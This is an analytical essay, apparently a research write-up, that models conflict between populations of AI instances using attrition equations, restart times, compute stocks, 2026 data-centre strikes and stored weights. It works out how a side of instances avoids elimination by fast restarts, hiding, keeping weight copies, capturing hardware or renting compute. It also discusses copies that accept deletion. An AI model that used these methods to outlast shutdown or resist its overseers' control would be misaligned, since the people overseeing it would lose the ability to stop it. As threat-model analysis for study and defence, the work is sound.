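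If c is 0.00005 an hour, 10,000 Y instances destroy each X instance after two hours on average, and X keeps about 9,230 running, as in the earlier example. Y needs 120,000 instances to reduce X to 5,000, and almost 12 million to reduce it to 100. Real instances come in whole numbers, so with enough opponents X might have none running at a particular moment. Destroying instances can't keep X at zero permanently, though, because the next restart adds an instance.

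The balance is also stable at any restart rate. Suppose both sides fire blind with the same c. In Bellany's test, a disturbance of one unit comes back around the loop as

[cy/(r + cy)] × [cx/(s + cx)]

Both fractions are below 1, so every disturbance dies away. In the slow-restart example, X won completely under aimed fire from a lead of 100, but under unaimed fire each side ends up with about 5,800 instances, whatever the starting numbers.

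A side can avoid elimination in these models either by restarting instances faster than the enemy can destroy them or by being hard to find. Slow restarts are therefore dangerous only for a side that the enemy can target.

### Refilling from storage and growing from running units

Much of this resilience comes from an assumption about where new units originate. In Bellany's equations, they come from outside the fighting force. In a biological population, they come from the members that are still alive, and the usual equation for growth up to a ceiling is then

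dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K)

where g is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. Ecologists call this logistic growth.

A side made up of AI instances could grow in either way. It refills from storage if a separate program starts new instances from stored weights whenever a machine is idle. It grows from running units if running instances have to start the new ones, as with a program that spreads by copying itself. In that case, the side needs some instances left to grow, even if it has a stored copy of the weights.

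Logistic growth is slow when x is small, because there are few units to do the copying, and slow again near the ceiling, because there is little room left. It is fastest at x = K/2, where it adds gK/4 units per unit of time. Fisheries scientists call this rate the maximum sustainable yield, and a steady loss above it wipes the population out. Refilling from storage is fastest when nothing is running, at rK units per unit of time, so with g = r it can withstand up to four times the loss.

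Suppose K is again 10,000, g and r are both 6 an hour, and the enemy destroys 12,000 instances an hour. A side that refills from storage settles at 8,000 running instances from any starting point, including zero. A side that grows from running instances can hold about 7,240, but only if it never falls below about 2,760. Below that level, it adds fewer instances than it loses, and it disappears. If the enemy destroys 16,000 an hour, the side that refills from storage settles at about 7,330, and the other disappears from any starting point.

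The two kinds of replacement also respond differently to a surprise attack. If 230 of 10,000 instances survive, a side that refills from storage starts almost 1,000 new ones a minute, while a side that grows from running instances starts about 23. If none survive, the second side starts no new ones, even after the enemy stops shooting.

Hiding also protects a side of this kind less than it protects a side with stored weights. Under unaimed fire, its numbers settle at K(1 − cy/g), which falls to zero when cy reaches g. With the same c as before, that takes 120,000 opponents. The same number would leave a side with stored weights at half its ceiling.

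Ecologists make a similar distinction for species scattered over many patches of habitat. A species can die out across the whole region if settlers come only from occupied patches, but if settlers also come from a mainland that never empties, they keep refilling patches no matter how often the local populations die out. Stored weights are like the mainland, so a side is hard to eliminate as long as the enemy can't reach them.

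### Stalemate in models of insurgency

Models of insurgency often end in stalemate too, although their replacements come from recruitment instead of a reserve. MacKay (2015), in *When Lanchester met Richardson, the outcome was stalemate*, combined attrition with Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for an arms race. In Richardson's model, each country adds forces in response to its rival's forces and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own. Bellany's equations have the same form, except that the term for the enemy's forces has the opposite sign. MacKay applied the combined model to a state and a rebel movement, in which the state's presence provokes people to join the rebels.

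MacKay found that the long-term outcome is typically a stable stalemate, rather than annihilation or endless escalation. He concluded that the state can't win by force alone and has to change the underlying parameters.

*When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay 2018, conference slides) shows how much this depends on who can aim. If both sides aim, the state wins when it provokes little recruitment, and a stalemate follows when it provokes a lot. If the rebels aim but the state has to fire without aiming, both levels of provocation lead to stalemate. The rebels become harder to hit as their numbers fall, and at some point recruitment matches their losses. The same mechanism keeps x above zero in the unaimed-fire equation for AI instances.

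The model in *When do armed revolts succeed* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2012) goes further in making the starting forces irrelevant. It tracks the share of the population each side controls. Everyone supports either Blue or Red, and these loyalties stay fixed even under occupation. Each side attacks from the areas where people support it, and fights more effectively for friendly territory than for hostile territory. Each side gains whatever area the other loses.

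The result depends on how loyalties divide and on how hard each side is to dislodge from its home areas. For Red, this difficulty is the rate at which it retakes its home areas divided by the rate at which Blue captures them. Blue wins only if this ratio is smaller than the number of Blue supporters per Red supporter. Red wins under the same condition with the sides swapped, and any other case ends in stalemate. If Blue has 40% support and Red has 60%, Blue wins only if Red's ratio is below two thirds, and Red wins only if Blue's is below 1.5.

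Neither condition depends on the initial size of the two forces. Atkinson and colleagues contrast this with classical Lanchester theory, where initial forces matter a great deal. The one exception is that each side must control some friendly territory at the start, because a side without any never mounts an attack. This is again the weakness of growth from running units, since a side can recover from a very small start but not from nothing.

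The model also covers foreign forces that help Blue and suffer no losses themselves, such as an air force that Red can't shoot down. In areas that support Blue, even a little of this help makes a Blue defeat impossible, but no amount of it there will bring victory. To win, Blue needs the foreign force to be effective enough in Red's home areas. Because Red can't reach the foreign force, it protects Blue from defeat much as stored weights protect a population of instances.

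Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data for estimating the rates, and they describe the model as a way of understanding cause and effect, not as a forecasting tool. Their caution seems justified. In *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011), which presents an earlier version of the model, Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress judged a long stalemate to be the most likely outcome in Libya under the conditions of that June. The rebels took Tripoli in August. This doesn't refute the model, in which the rebels could win if foreign forces helped attack the areas that supported the regime, but it shows how quickly the parameters can change.

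In Atkinson and colleagues' model, every stalemate also becomes unstable if the population is opportunistic, switching its support towards whichever side controls more of the country. Success then brings more support and further success, until one side takes everything. Bellany's balance assumes that K and L stay fixed however the fighting goes, so the same kind of feedback could upset it. If instances could capture the hardware that their opponents run on, a side that was ahead would raise its own ceiling and lower the other's.

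## What it takes to restart an AI instance

The restart times in the examples so far were invented. Real measurements exist for ordinary operation, because companies that serve large models have to restart them after crashes and start extra copies when demand rises. A small model typically takes about a minute to start, and one of the largest takes about five. These measurements don't cover restarts that an opponent is trying to prevent.

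### The steps of a restart

If an attacker kills the program that runs a model but leaves the machine intact, the owner first has to find out. A monitoring program typically contacts each server every few seconds and treats a missing reply as a failure, so it detects a dead process quickly. It can take much longer to detect a process that still replies but has stopped doing useful work.

A scheduling program then picks hardware for the replacement. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) points out that the accelerators (the chips that do the model's calculations) often still work after a software failure. The owner can reuse any that work and replace the rest. Companies routinely keep spare chips, according to the same paper, because a failed copy of a model takes several minutes to come back and the remaining copies must carry its load in the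 meantime.

Next, the server reads the weights from storage into the accelerators' memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so reading it at 10 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds. At two bytes per weight, it takes 200 seconds. If the storage delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the one-byte version loads in 20 seconds.

The model still isn't ready to use at that point. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, has to start its processes, compile the model for the particular chip, and do a trial run to see how much memory is left for working contexts. Then it rebuilds the lost instance's context from a log or a saved copy, and the instance continues from the last recorded point.

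### Measured startup times

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed how long servers took to start models that were new to them. Models with 1 to 14 billion parameters took 57 to 85 seconds, and reading the weights accounted for only 5–11% of that time. A model with 7 billion parameters, for example, took 74 seconds, including 24 for compiling and 7 for reading the weights.

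Bigger models take longer to restart. In *InstantInfer* (2026), Yuan, He and colleagues measured about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this delay to the software, which reads the model in many small pieces, one after another, and starts each process only when the one above it is ready. Storage speed explains little of the delay. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 140 gigabytes, which the faster of their two test clusters could in principle deliver in under three seconds. Their rewritten software loaded weights up to 32 times faster and produced its first output up to 7.2 times sooner.

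Yuan and colleagues found that loading the model took up most of the startup time, but Kim and colleagues measured 5–11%. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues kept the compiled code from an earlier run, while Kim and colleagues compiled from scratch and used a loader designed for speed. If an attacker kills an instance and the owner restarts it on the same machine, the compiled code should still be on the disk, so the restart skips compilation.

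Software changes can also quickly make these figures outdated. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, ran one model on nine successive versions of a popular engine, and the slowest version took more than four times as long to start as the fastest.

Weights can move between the memories of different machines much faster than they load in these tests. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending new weights for models of up to a trillion parameters from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports 7.2 seconds for a trillion-parameter model, down from 53 seconds with the older method of broadcasting the weights. Both figures are for engines already running, so a restart after a crash would take longer. But they suggest the five minutes for a large model could shrink a lot.

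Instances start more slowly when many are launched at once, because they compete for processors and storage. Yuan and colleagues saw startup times rise as they launched more instances together on one machine, up to eight. Under the restart rule given earlier, each empty place refills independently, so the rule is only roughly true after a large attack.

A second attack soon after the first could also do more damage, because instances may take longer to restart. Kim and colleagues cut startup to between 11 and 21 seconds by sharing compiled code among servers and keeping a partly prepared process ready on each. Every start uses up one of these processes, and a start that came before the server had prepared a replacement took 33 seconds instead of about 15.

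Recovery can take much longer than any of these startup times. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) gives a recovery time of up to ten minutes when a system that serves a model from several machines loses one of them.

### Rebuilding the working context

An engine usually runs many instances at once, and they share one set of weights in memory. If an attacker ends one instance but leaves the engine running, the engine can restart it without reloading the weights. It only has to reread the instance's text, which is fast when the text is short. For 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Yuan and colleagues give a delay of 0.08 to 0.81 seconds before the first new output. If the attacker kills the engine, every instance on it stops and has to wait minutes for the engine to restart, unless other engines have room.

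Rereading is necessary because the engine keeps its intermediate results for all the text so far, called the KV cache, in the accelerators' memory, and they are lost when the engine fails. *LUMEN* (2026) describes two standard ways to recover the cache. Surviving machines can process the whole text again from the beginning, or load a copy that another machine has been keeping.

The first method needs very little storage, since a log of 200,000 tokens takes up about a megabyte, but processing the log again takes compute. The second method avoids that compute but needs far more space. The cache for long inputs can exceed 300 gigabytes, according to *GhostServe* (2026). Reading 300 gigabytes back at 10 gigabytes a second takes 30 seconds, and saving the cache can slow the instance down.

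The system in *KevlarFlow* copies the cache to other machines in the background, so that an instance can continue elsewhere without starting over. *FailSafe* (2025) reports that backing up the cache and fetching weights only as needed made recovery 183 times faster, but this figure applies when some of the chips in a group fail and the others keep running. An attack that disables the whole group and the machines that hold the backup would leave only the log to restart from.

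### The restart rate and the cost of a lost instance

Suppose a large model takes 300 seconds to start, and detecting the failure, assigning hardware and rebuilding the context take another 60 seconds (an invented figure). The average restart time is six minutes, so r is 10 an hour. If a small model starts in 20 seconds and the other steps still take 60 seconds, r is 45 an hour. The earlier example with 10,000 places on each side used an r of 6 an hour, which corresponds to a ten-minute recovery.

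If both sides restart instances in six minutes, their balance is stable only if T, the average time an instance needs to destroy an opponent, is longer than six minutes. It is unknown whether real instances would need that long.

Even when the restart is quick, the owner of a lost instance gets no work from it during the downtime, spends compute on rebuilding its context, and has to repeat any unsaved work. All three losses can be counted in tokens, which the table prices at one dollar per million, an invented round figure. The table also assumes that the instance writes 50 tokens a second, has a context of 200,000 tokens and saves its work every ten minutes, so an attack destroys five minutes of work on average.

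| Cost | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime of six minutes | 18,000 | 1.8 cents |
| Rereading the context | 200,000 | 20 cents |
| Repeating five minutes of work | 15,000 | 1.5 cents |
| Total | 233,000 | 23 cents |

Rereading makes up most of the total. Companies usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so rereading's share of the actual cost is probably smaller. A saved cache would remove most of the rereading.

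Restart costs add up in a long stalemate. In the example with 10,000 places, six-minute restarts would keep about 9,520 instances running on each side, and each side would lose about 114,000 a day. At 23 cents each, those losses cost about $27,000 a day, while everything the running instances write in a day is worth about $41,000 at the same price. A side can therefore stay near its maximum numbers and still spend a large part of its compute on recovering.

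Unsaved work is cheap here only because the instance saves so often. Suppose its task takes eight hours and the average instance survives for two. If it has to start again from the beginning after every loss, and losses strike at random, the average time to finish is

(m + R)(e^(t/m) − 1)

where m is the average survival time, R the restart time and t the length of the task. With m = 2 hours, R = 0.1 and t = 8, that is about 113 hours, because only one attempt in 55 lasts long enough. If the instance saves every ten minutes, each ten-minute stretch counts as a separate short task, and the whole job takes just under nine hours. The number of instances running is the same in both cases, so the attrition equations wouldn't show the difference.

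The price of a token is also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question at 75% accuracy dropped from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If the price of a lost instance fell at the average rate, it would drop from 23 cents to less than 2 cents in a year.

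That would overstate the saving for a side that always runs the newest model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell somewhat more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, while the cost of running the most capable models rose 3 to 18 times a year. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a performance level is new to 32% two years later. They caution that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

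Cheaper tokens raise r if the saving comes from a smaller model that can do the same work, since a smaller model loads faster and so restarts sooner. If the same model just costs less to run, it still takes five minutes to start, so r doesn't change.

### Replacements that keep their skill

Human replacements usually have less experience than the people they replace, and Morse and Kimball give an idea of how much this can matter. They followed one American bomber command over Japan for six months during the Second World War. To measure effectiveness, they multiplied the hours each plane spent on bombing missions per month by its average bomb load and by the share of its bombs that fell within 1,000 feet of the target.

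This measure hardly changed from June to August, when the command did not emphasise practice. The crews then began to spend a little over 10% of their flying time on practice bombing. By the end of November, a plane and its crew were about ten times as effective as they had been at the start of September.

Practice can't have produced all of the tenfold rise. Much of the increase in bomb load came from stripping unnecessary weight out of the planes. Flying hours rose mainly because of better maintenance, modifications to the aircraft and cooler weather. A new formation also let a few specially trained lead crews control the bombing for everyone. Morse and Kimball acknowledge these causes but still consider practice the most important. They had no command without the practice to compare against, so nobody can say how much of the rise it produced.

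Under the square law, a force whose units are a tenth as effective as the enemy's needs √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many units to match it. An air force that loses its veteran crews may therefore regain its old numbers long before it regains its old strength. In the equations, b would fall after heavy losses and recover only as the new crews gained experience.

A restarted AI instance doesn't need new training, because its skill is in the weights, which are the same in every copy. The replacement starts with the same abilities and flaws that the lost instance started with. Anything the lost instance learned during the fight is in its working context, and the replacement has that only if the owner saved it. But if one instance records a useful trick in a shared file, thousands of others can read it, whereas each bomber crew had to practice for itself.

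### Copies that accept their own deletion

A side's tolerance for losses also depends on what a loss means to it. Emulations are hypothetical programs that reproduce the working of a particular human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulation copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

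He first argues that an owner could raise productivity by saving an emulation at its most alert, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards to free the hardware for a new one. This might multiply output several times over, but it requires enormous numbers of deletions, and a copy that cared about its own survival would try to escape. Groups that accept deletion would therefore produce more from the same hardware. In a market where emulations earn barely enough to pay for their computing, these groups could outbid other groups for it.

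Shulman then imagines a conflict between two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. If the attackers care about their own survival, a 90% chance of death gives each of them a strong reason not to strike. A superorganism could replace the lost members quickly, so it would regard the same losses as no worse than its daily deletions, and the threat of retaliation might not deter it.

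In Shulman's scenario, the superorganism is indifferent to losing members, but their replacements have to wait for new hardware, which the winner builds with the spoils of war.

One reason a copy might accept deletion is the view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, so that someone sufficiently like you carries on your life. If the owner deletes an emulation and replaces it with a copy made the night before, that might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking, a comparison Shulman credits to the economist Robin Hanson (1994).

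Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which a little over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death. He notes that the question concerned a single successor, not a copy that is already living its own life. Even someone who believes that deletion is death could accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

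This attitude doesn't change a, b, r or s in the attrition equations. It affects how long a side will continue a stalemate, because the side counts each loss as only 23 cents of computing. An owner might also accept these losses without the instances' consent, if the instances can't resist.

The main objection is that a copy without an instance's unique memories does not fully replace it. Hanson's comparison involves one forgotten night, and Shulman's copies mostly run for a short time before returning to a saved state. An instance that has spent three weeks mapping an opponent's network has more to lose. If its latest copy dates from before that work, the replacement will have none of what it learned, although the equations count each instance as one unit.

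The strength of this objection depends on what the owner has recorded. An emulation's memories are changes to the simulated brain itself, so preserving them means saving the whole brain again. What a language model instance has learned since it started is mostly text it has read or written, so a new instance can reread a complete log of that text and continue from almost the same point. The objection then applies only to whatever the log is missing, though whether the original had survived would still be an open question. An attacker who can't prevent restarts therefore does the most damage by striking instances that haven't been saved for a long time.

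## Compute as the limit on how many instances can run

Restarting an instance also takes free hardware, and the earlier examples assumed room for 10,000 instances on each side. In practice, the ceiling K is a side's stock of inference compute, C, divided by the compute one instance needs. Y's ceiling L follows from its stock D in the same way. When both sides run the same model on similar hardware, the ratio of their ceilings, K/L, equals the ratio of their compute, C/D.

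A side can also run more instances on the same hardware by switching to a smaller model. Halving the compute per instance doubles the number of instances that can run. Under the square law without restarts, this makes the side stronger if an instance of the smaller model is more than a quarter as effective as one of the larger.

### How many instances one company could run

Analysts often count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

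Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference, so C was about 870,000 H100-equivalents.

Suppose one H100-equivalent generates 1,000 tokens a second, shared among all the instances on it, and each instance generates 50 a second, as in the earlier cost table. Each chip then serves 20 instances, and OpenAI could run at most about 17 million. The figure of 1,000 tokens a second could easily be several times too high or too low, because speed depends on the model and on how much text it is working from.

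Memory may lower the ceiling a lot. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 of them. If 16 chips share one copy of the weights, 280 gigabytes remain for working contexts. If an instance with a long context needs 10 gigabytes (also an assumption), those 16 chips can run 28 instances, and the whole fleet can run about 1.5 million. Sharing one copy among 64 chips leaves more memory per chip for contexts and raises the total to about 5.6 million.

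On these assumptions, K is therefore somewhere between one million and twenty million. Even the low end is about 150 times the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

Because memory matters so much, a count of H100-equivalents can be a poor guide to K. Epoch AI now also publishes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Its *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

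Older estimates started from training compute. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered the first AI system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

Karnofsky had to take the compute needed for both training and running a model from a theoretical forecast, but his method can now be tried on a real model. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, that is about 40,000 chips working for a year. At 20 instances per chip, the same chips could run 800,000 instances for a year, which is hundreds of times fewer than Karnofsky expected for his future system.

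The training run has also become a less useful starting point for estimating K. OpenAI's inference hardware alone amounts to more than twenty times those 40,000 chips, so K depends on the size of a company's whole fleet and the share it is willing to use for inference.

A more recent forecast is closer to the fleet estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, predicts that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, in line with the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. Each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the work they do may not be so far from that of Karnofsky's hundreds of millions.

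### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading AI developers at the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
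| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million had been sold worldwide by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used less than 40% of those running.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

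The stock of AI compute is growing very quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* reports that shipments from the last two years make up a large majority of all AI compute in existence.

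This growth makes it easier to recover from a one-time loss. Suppose a side's stock of chips would normally grow 2.5-fold each year. If it loses half its present stock but new chips arrive as planned, it has 80% of what it would otherwise have had after one year, and 92% after two. If it instead keeps its whole stock but gets no new chips for a year, it ends that year with only 40% of what it would otherwise have had. So over a year or more, interrupting deliveries can do more harm than destroying half the existing hardware.

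A growing share of the compute stock is also in very large sites. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. That site has almost three fifths as much compute as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

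### Attacks on data centres in 2026

How long replacement takes depends on what the owner has lost. Newly delivered chips take weeks or months to install and bring into operation, even when a building and power are ready, according to *AI Chip Owners*. A new building can take a year or more to build, and in some places a new grid connection takes even longer. Two series of drone strikes in 2026 give a better idea of how long recovery takes after an attack.

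At the beginning of March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and another drone damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain by striking nearby. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS had warned of a prolonged recovery. AWS divides each region into zones so that a failure in one should leave the others working. Nation Thailand reported that on 3 March two of the three zones in the UAE were significantly impaired, while the third was working normally.

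The strikes caused structural damage and cut off power, and some of the firefighting caused water damage. In mid-September, more than six months later, AWS was still replacing infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline, but most customers were already running again in other regions, from backups or from data they could still copy.

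AWS described its losses in zones and not in chips, so it isn't clear how much AI capacity was among them.

Yandex, the largest Russian internet company, lost a larger share of its capacity. Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three of its six major data centres. Those at Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and several modules at Kaluga failed, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

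The struck sites housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, with a combined speed of 50.36 petaflops. Supercomputer rankings measure speed in more precise arithmetic than 8-bit, and an H100 reaches at most about 67 teraflops at that precision. By that measure, the three machines together were equivalent to roughly a thousand H100s. This is a serious loss for Russia, but it is well under 1% of the capacity at New Carlisle. Neither series of strikes is known to have hit a site close to that size.

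Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) explains how a fire can ruin servers without reaching them. The data centres cool their equipment with outside air, so fans could have drawn soot in through the filters. The carbon in soot conducts electricity and can cause short circuits between closely spaced contacts on a circuit board. All three supercomputers were out of service indefinitely, though the extent of the damage was uncertain. Specialists said cleaning could take months and replacing Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

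Other estimates also ran to months or years. An industry source told the newspaper *Kommersant* that deliveries of new equipment could take up to six months, The Insider reported. Other market participants thought it nearly impossible to get much server equipment before the end of 2026. Industry experts cited in JustMedia's *Эксперты* (2026) expected full restoration by 2028.

Yandex's services recovered much faster than its hardware. Vedomosti reported in *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) that the key functions of all services were back by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike. As with AWS's customers, software came back wherever there was working hardware to run it. This took far longer than the few minutes a single instance needs, because Yandex had to move a whole company's services onto its remaining capacity.

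### A lost instance and a lost server

A side can replace a lost instance in the time it takes to restart one, but if it loses the server the instance ran on, it has to replace the hardware. If a restart takes ten minutes and a server takes an assumed 90 days to replace, losing the server sets the side back about 13,000 times as long. With six months, the longest delivery estimate for Yandex, the ratio is about 26,000.

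To keep one place empty for 90 days without damaging the hardware, an attacker would have to end about 13,000 new instances in a row, each as soon as it started. So even if destroying a place takes a thousand times as much effort as ending an instance, it deprives the other side of about 13 times as much running time for the same effort.

The costs in money differ by a similar factor. New Carlisle cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $2,500 per place if each chip serves 20 instances. The earlier estimate for a lost instance was 23 cents, so a place costs about 11,000 times as much.

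The ratio of 13,000 assumes that the conflict lasts at least 90 days. In a one-day fight, the owner of a destroyed place loses at most a day of running time, so the ratio is only 144. In a one-hour fight, it is 6. An attacker with a short-term aim may therefore prefer to end instances rather than destroy places.

### Destroying, disconnecting and capturing compute

An attacker can take away a place where its opponent runs an instance without wrecking the server. It could cut the power or the network link, or persuade a cloud company to close the opponent's account. The hardware still works, so the opponent can run an instance there again within one restart time after the power, link or account is restored. An engineer might repair a cable in a day, but a cloud company could refuse service indefinitely and rent the same chips to someone else.

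When a data centre loses only its network link, the instances inside may keep running, but they don't count towards x because they can't act on anything outside. An opponent outside can't reach them over the network either, and they don't need to be restarted when the link comes back.

Capture also adds to the attacker's compute, so if X captures some of Y's hardware, D falls and C rises by the same amount. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 places on each side, with ten-minute restarts and each instance destroying one opponent every two hours. In each case X takes 2,000 places from Y, and the totals for running instances are the levels at which the two sides settle.

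| What X does to 2,000 of Y's places | X's places | Y's places | X's instances running | Y's instances running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,231 | 9,231 |
| Destroys or disconnects them | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,399 | 7,217 |
| Captures and uses them | 12,000 | 8,000 | 11,413 | 7,049 |

Capture gives X a lead of about 4,360 instances, exactly twice the lead that destruction gives. Nearly all of the difference comes from X's new places, since Y is hardly worse off than if X had destroyed the hardware.

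X gets this extra benefit only if it can load its own weights onto the captured machines. Sending the weights is not much of an obstacle, since a 1,000-gigabyte file takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. But the captured chips need enough memory for the model, and X needs software that runs on them. A company that has only used Nvidia chips might need a lot of engineering work to run its model well on Google's TPUs.

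X also has to keep control of the site. If Y's staff can still switch off the power, they can turn a capture into a disconnection, and neither side can use the hardware. This is a particular problem for an attacker that breaks in over a network with nobody on site. Until X's own instances are running there, capture has the same effect on the balance as disconnection.

If the captures continue, the ceilings keep shifting in X's favour, which Bellany's fixed K and L can't represent.

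### Spare capacity and rented compute

Losing hardware reduces the number of running instances only if the hardware was in use or the owner has nowhere else to run them. Yandex had partly prepared for such a loss. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, citing BBC News Russian, describes regular drills in which the company shut down one of its six data centres and shifted the load to the other five.

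Suppose, for simplicity, that the six were equal in size and five sixths full. After losing one, the company could still carry its whole load, but after losing three, it could carry only 60%. Yandex's cloud service switched to emergency mode after the third strike, and one analyst took this to mean that it had run out of spare capacity. By then, it was restricting requests for additional resources. The harm from the first loss is therefore a poor predictor of the harm from the next, because the first may use up the reserve that made it harmless.

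AI developers can also draw on the compute they use for research and training. If OpenAI lost half of its fleet and moved all the rest to inference, it could run about as many instances as before. But it would have to stop developing new models, which would put it at a disadvantage in a long conflict. Switching compute to inference also takes time, and hardware set up for training may not be ideal for running instances.

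A side can also rent replacement compute. The Insider reported that Yandex made agreements with three rivals, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to speed up the transfer of affected customers' services. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with its own AI division. A company can therefore get more compute than it normally uses if it can pay and someone will rent to it.

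Replacing half of OpenAI's fleet would take about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 5% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. But other customers are already using most of that compute. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing and inference capacity is. After the strikes on Yandex, Russian market participants expected shortages to push up the price of servers and cloud services. A side that can outbid other customers might get capacity within days, while another with the same losses might have to wait for new chips.

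Renting also changes which attacks are likely to work. If a company rents from several providers in different countries, an attacker can't stop it by destroying a single site. But the providers can disconnect it without any physical attack, and five companies own most of the compute. Two opponents might also rent from the same provider. In that case, destroying the data centre could shut down the attacker's own instances too, and the side the provider favours has an advantage that doesn't appear in C or D.

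Yandex then opened new cloud zones at secret locations in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Secrecy protects data centres much as it protects instances under unaimed fire, but very large sites are harder to keep secret. A data centre that draws a gigawatt needs power lines and cooling equipment that are difficult to hide, so a side that wants to hide its hardware probably has to spread it over many smaller sites.

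## Stored copies of the weights and the condition for elimination

A side that loses all its hardware can still come back if it has kept its weights, because it can load them onto machines it buys, rents or captures later. To eliminate it permanently, an opponent has to leave it without any usable copy, either in storage or on a running machine.

If X loses its compute, K and x in Bellany's restart term, r(K − x), fall to zero, but r doesn't change. X is then dormant, and its instances return as soon as K rises again. If X instead loses every copy of its weights, r falls to zero, and new hardware can't restart any instances.

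A copy of the weights is usable only if it is complete and its owner can decrypt it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, lists only two other things that a thief would need to run stolen weights: inference compute and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights. An owner who restarts from an old backup needs the same two things.

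A running machine counts as a stored copy because its memory contains the weights, which the owner can in principle write back to a disk. OpenAI's inference hardware at the end of 2025 had room for about 54,000 loaded copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 chips per copy. Erasing every disk would not eliminate a side with that many loaded copies while its machines kept running. However, loaded copies are lost when the power fails, while an unpowered disk can keep its contents for years.

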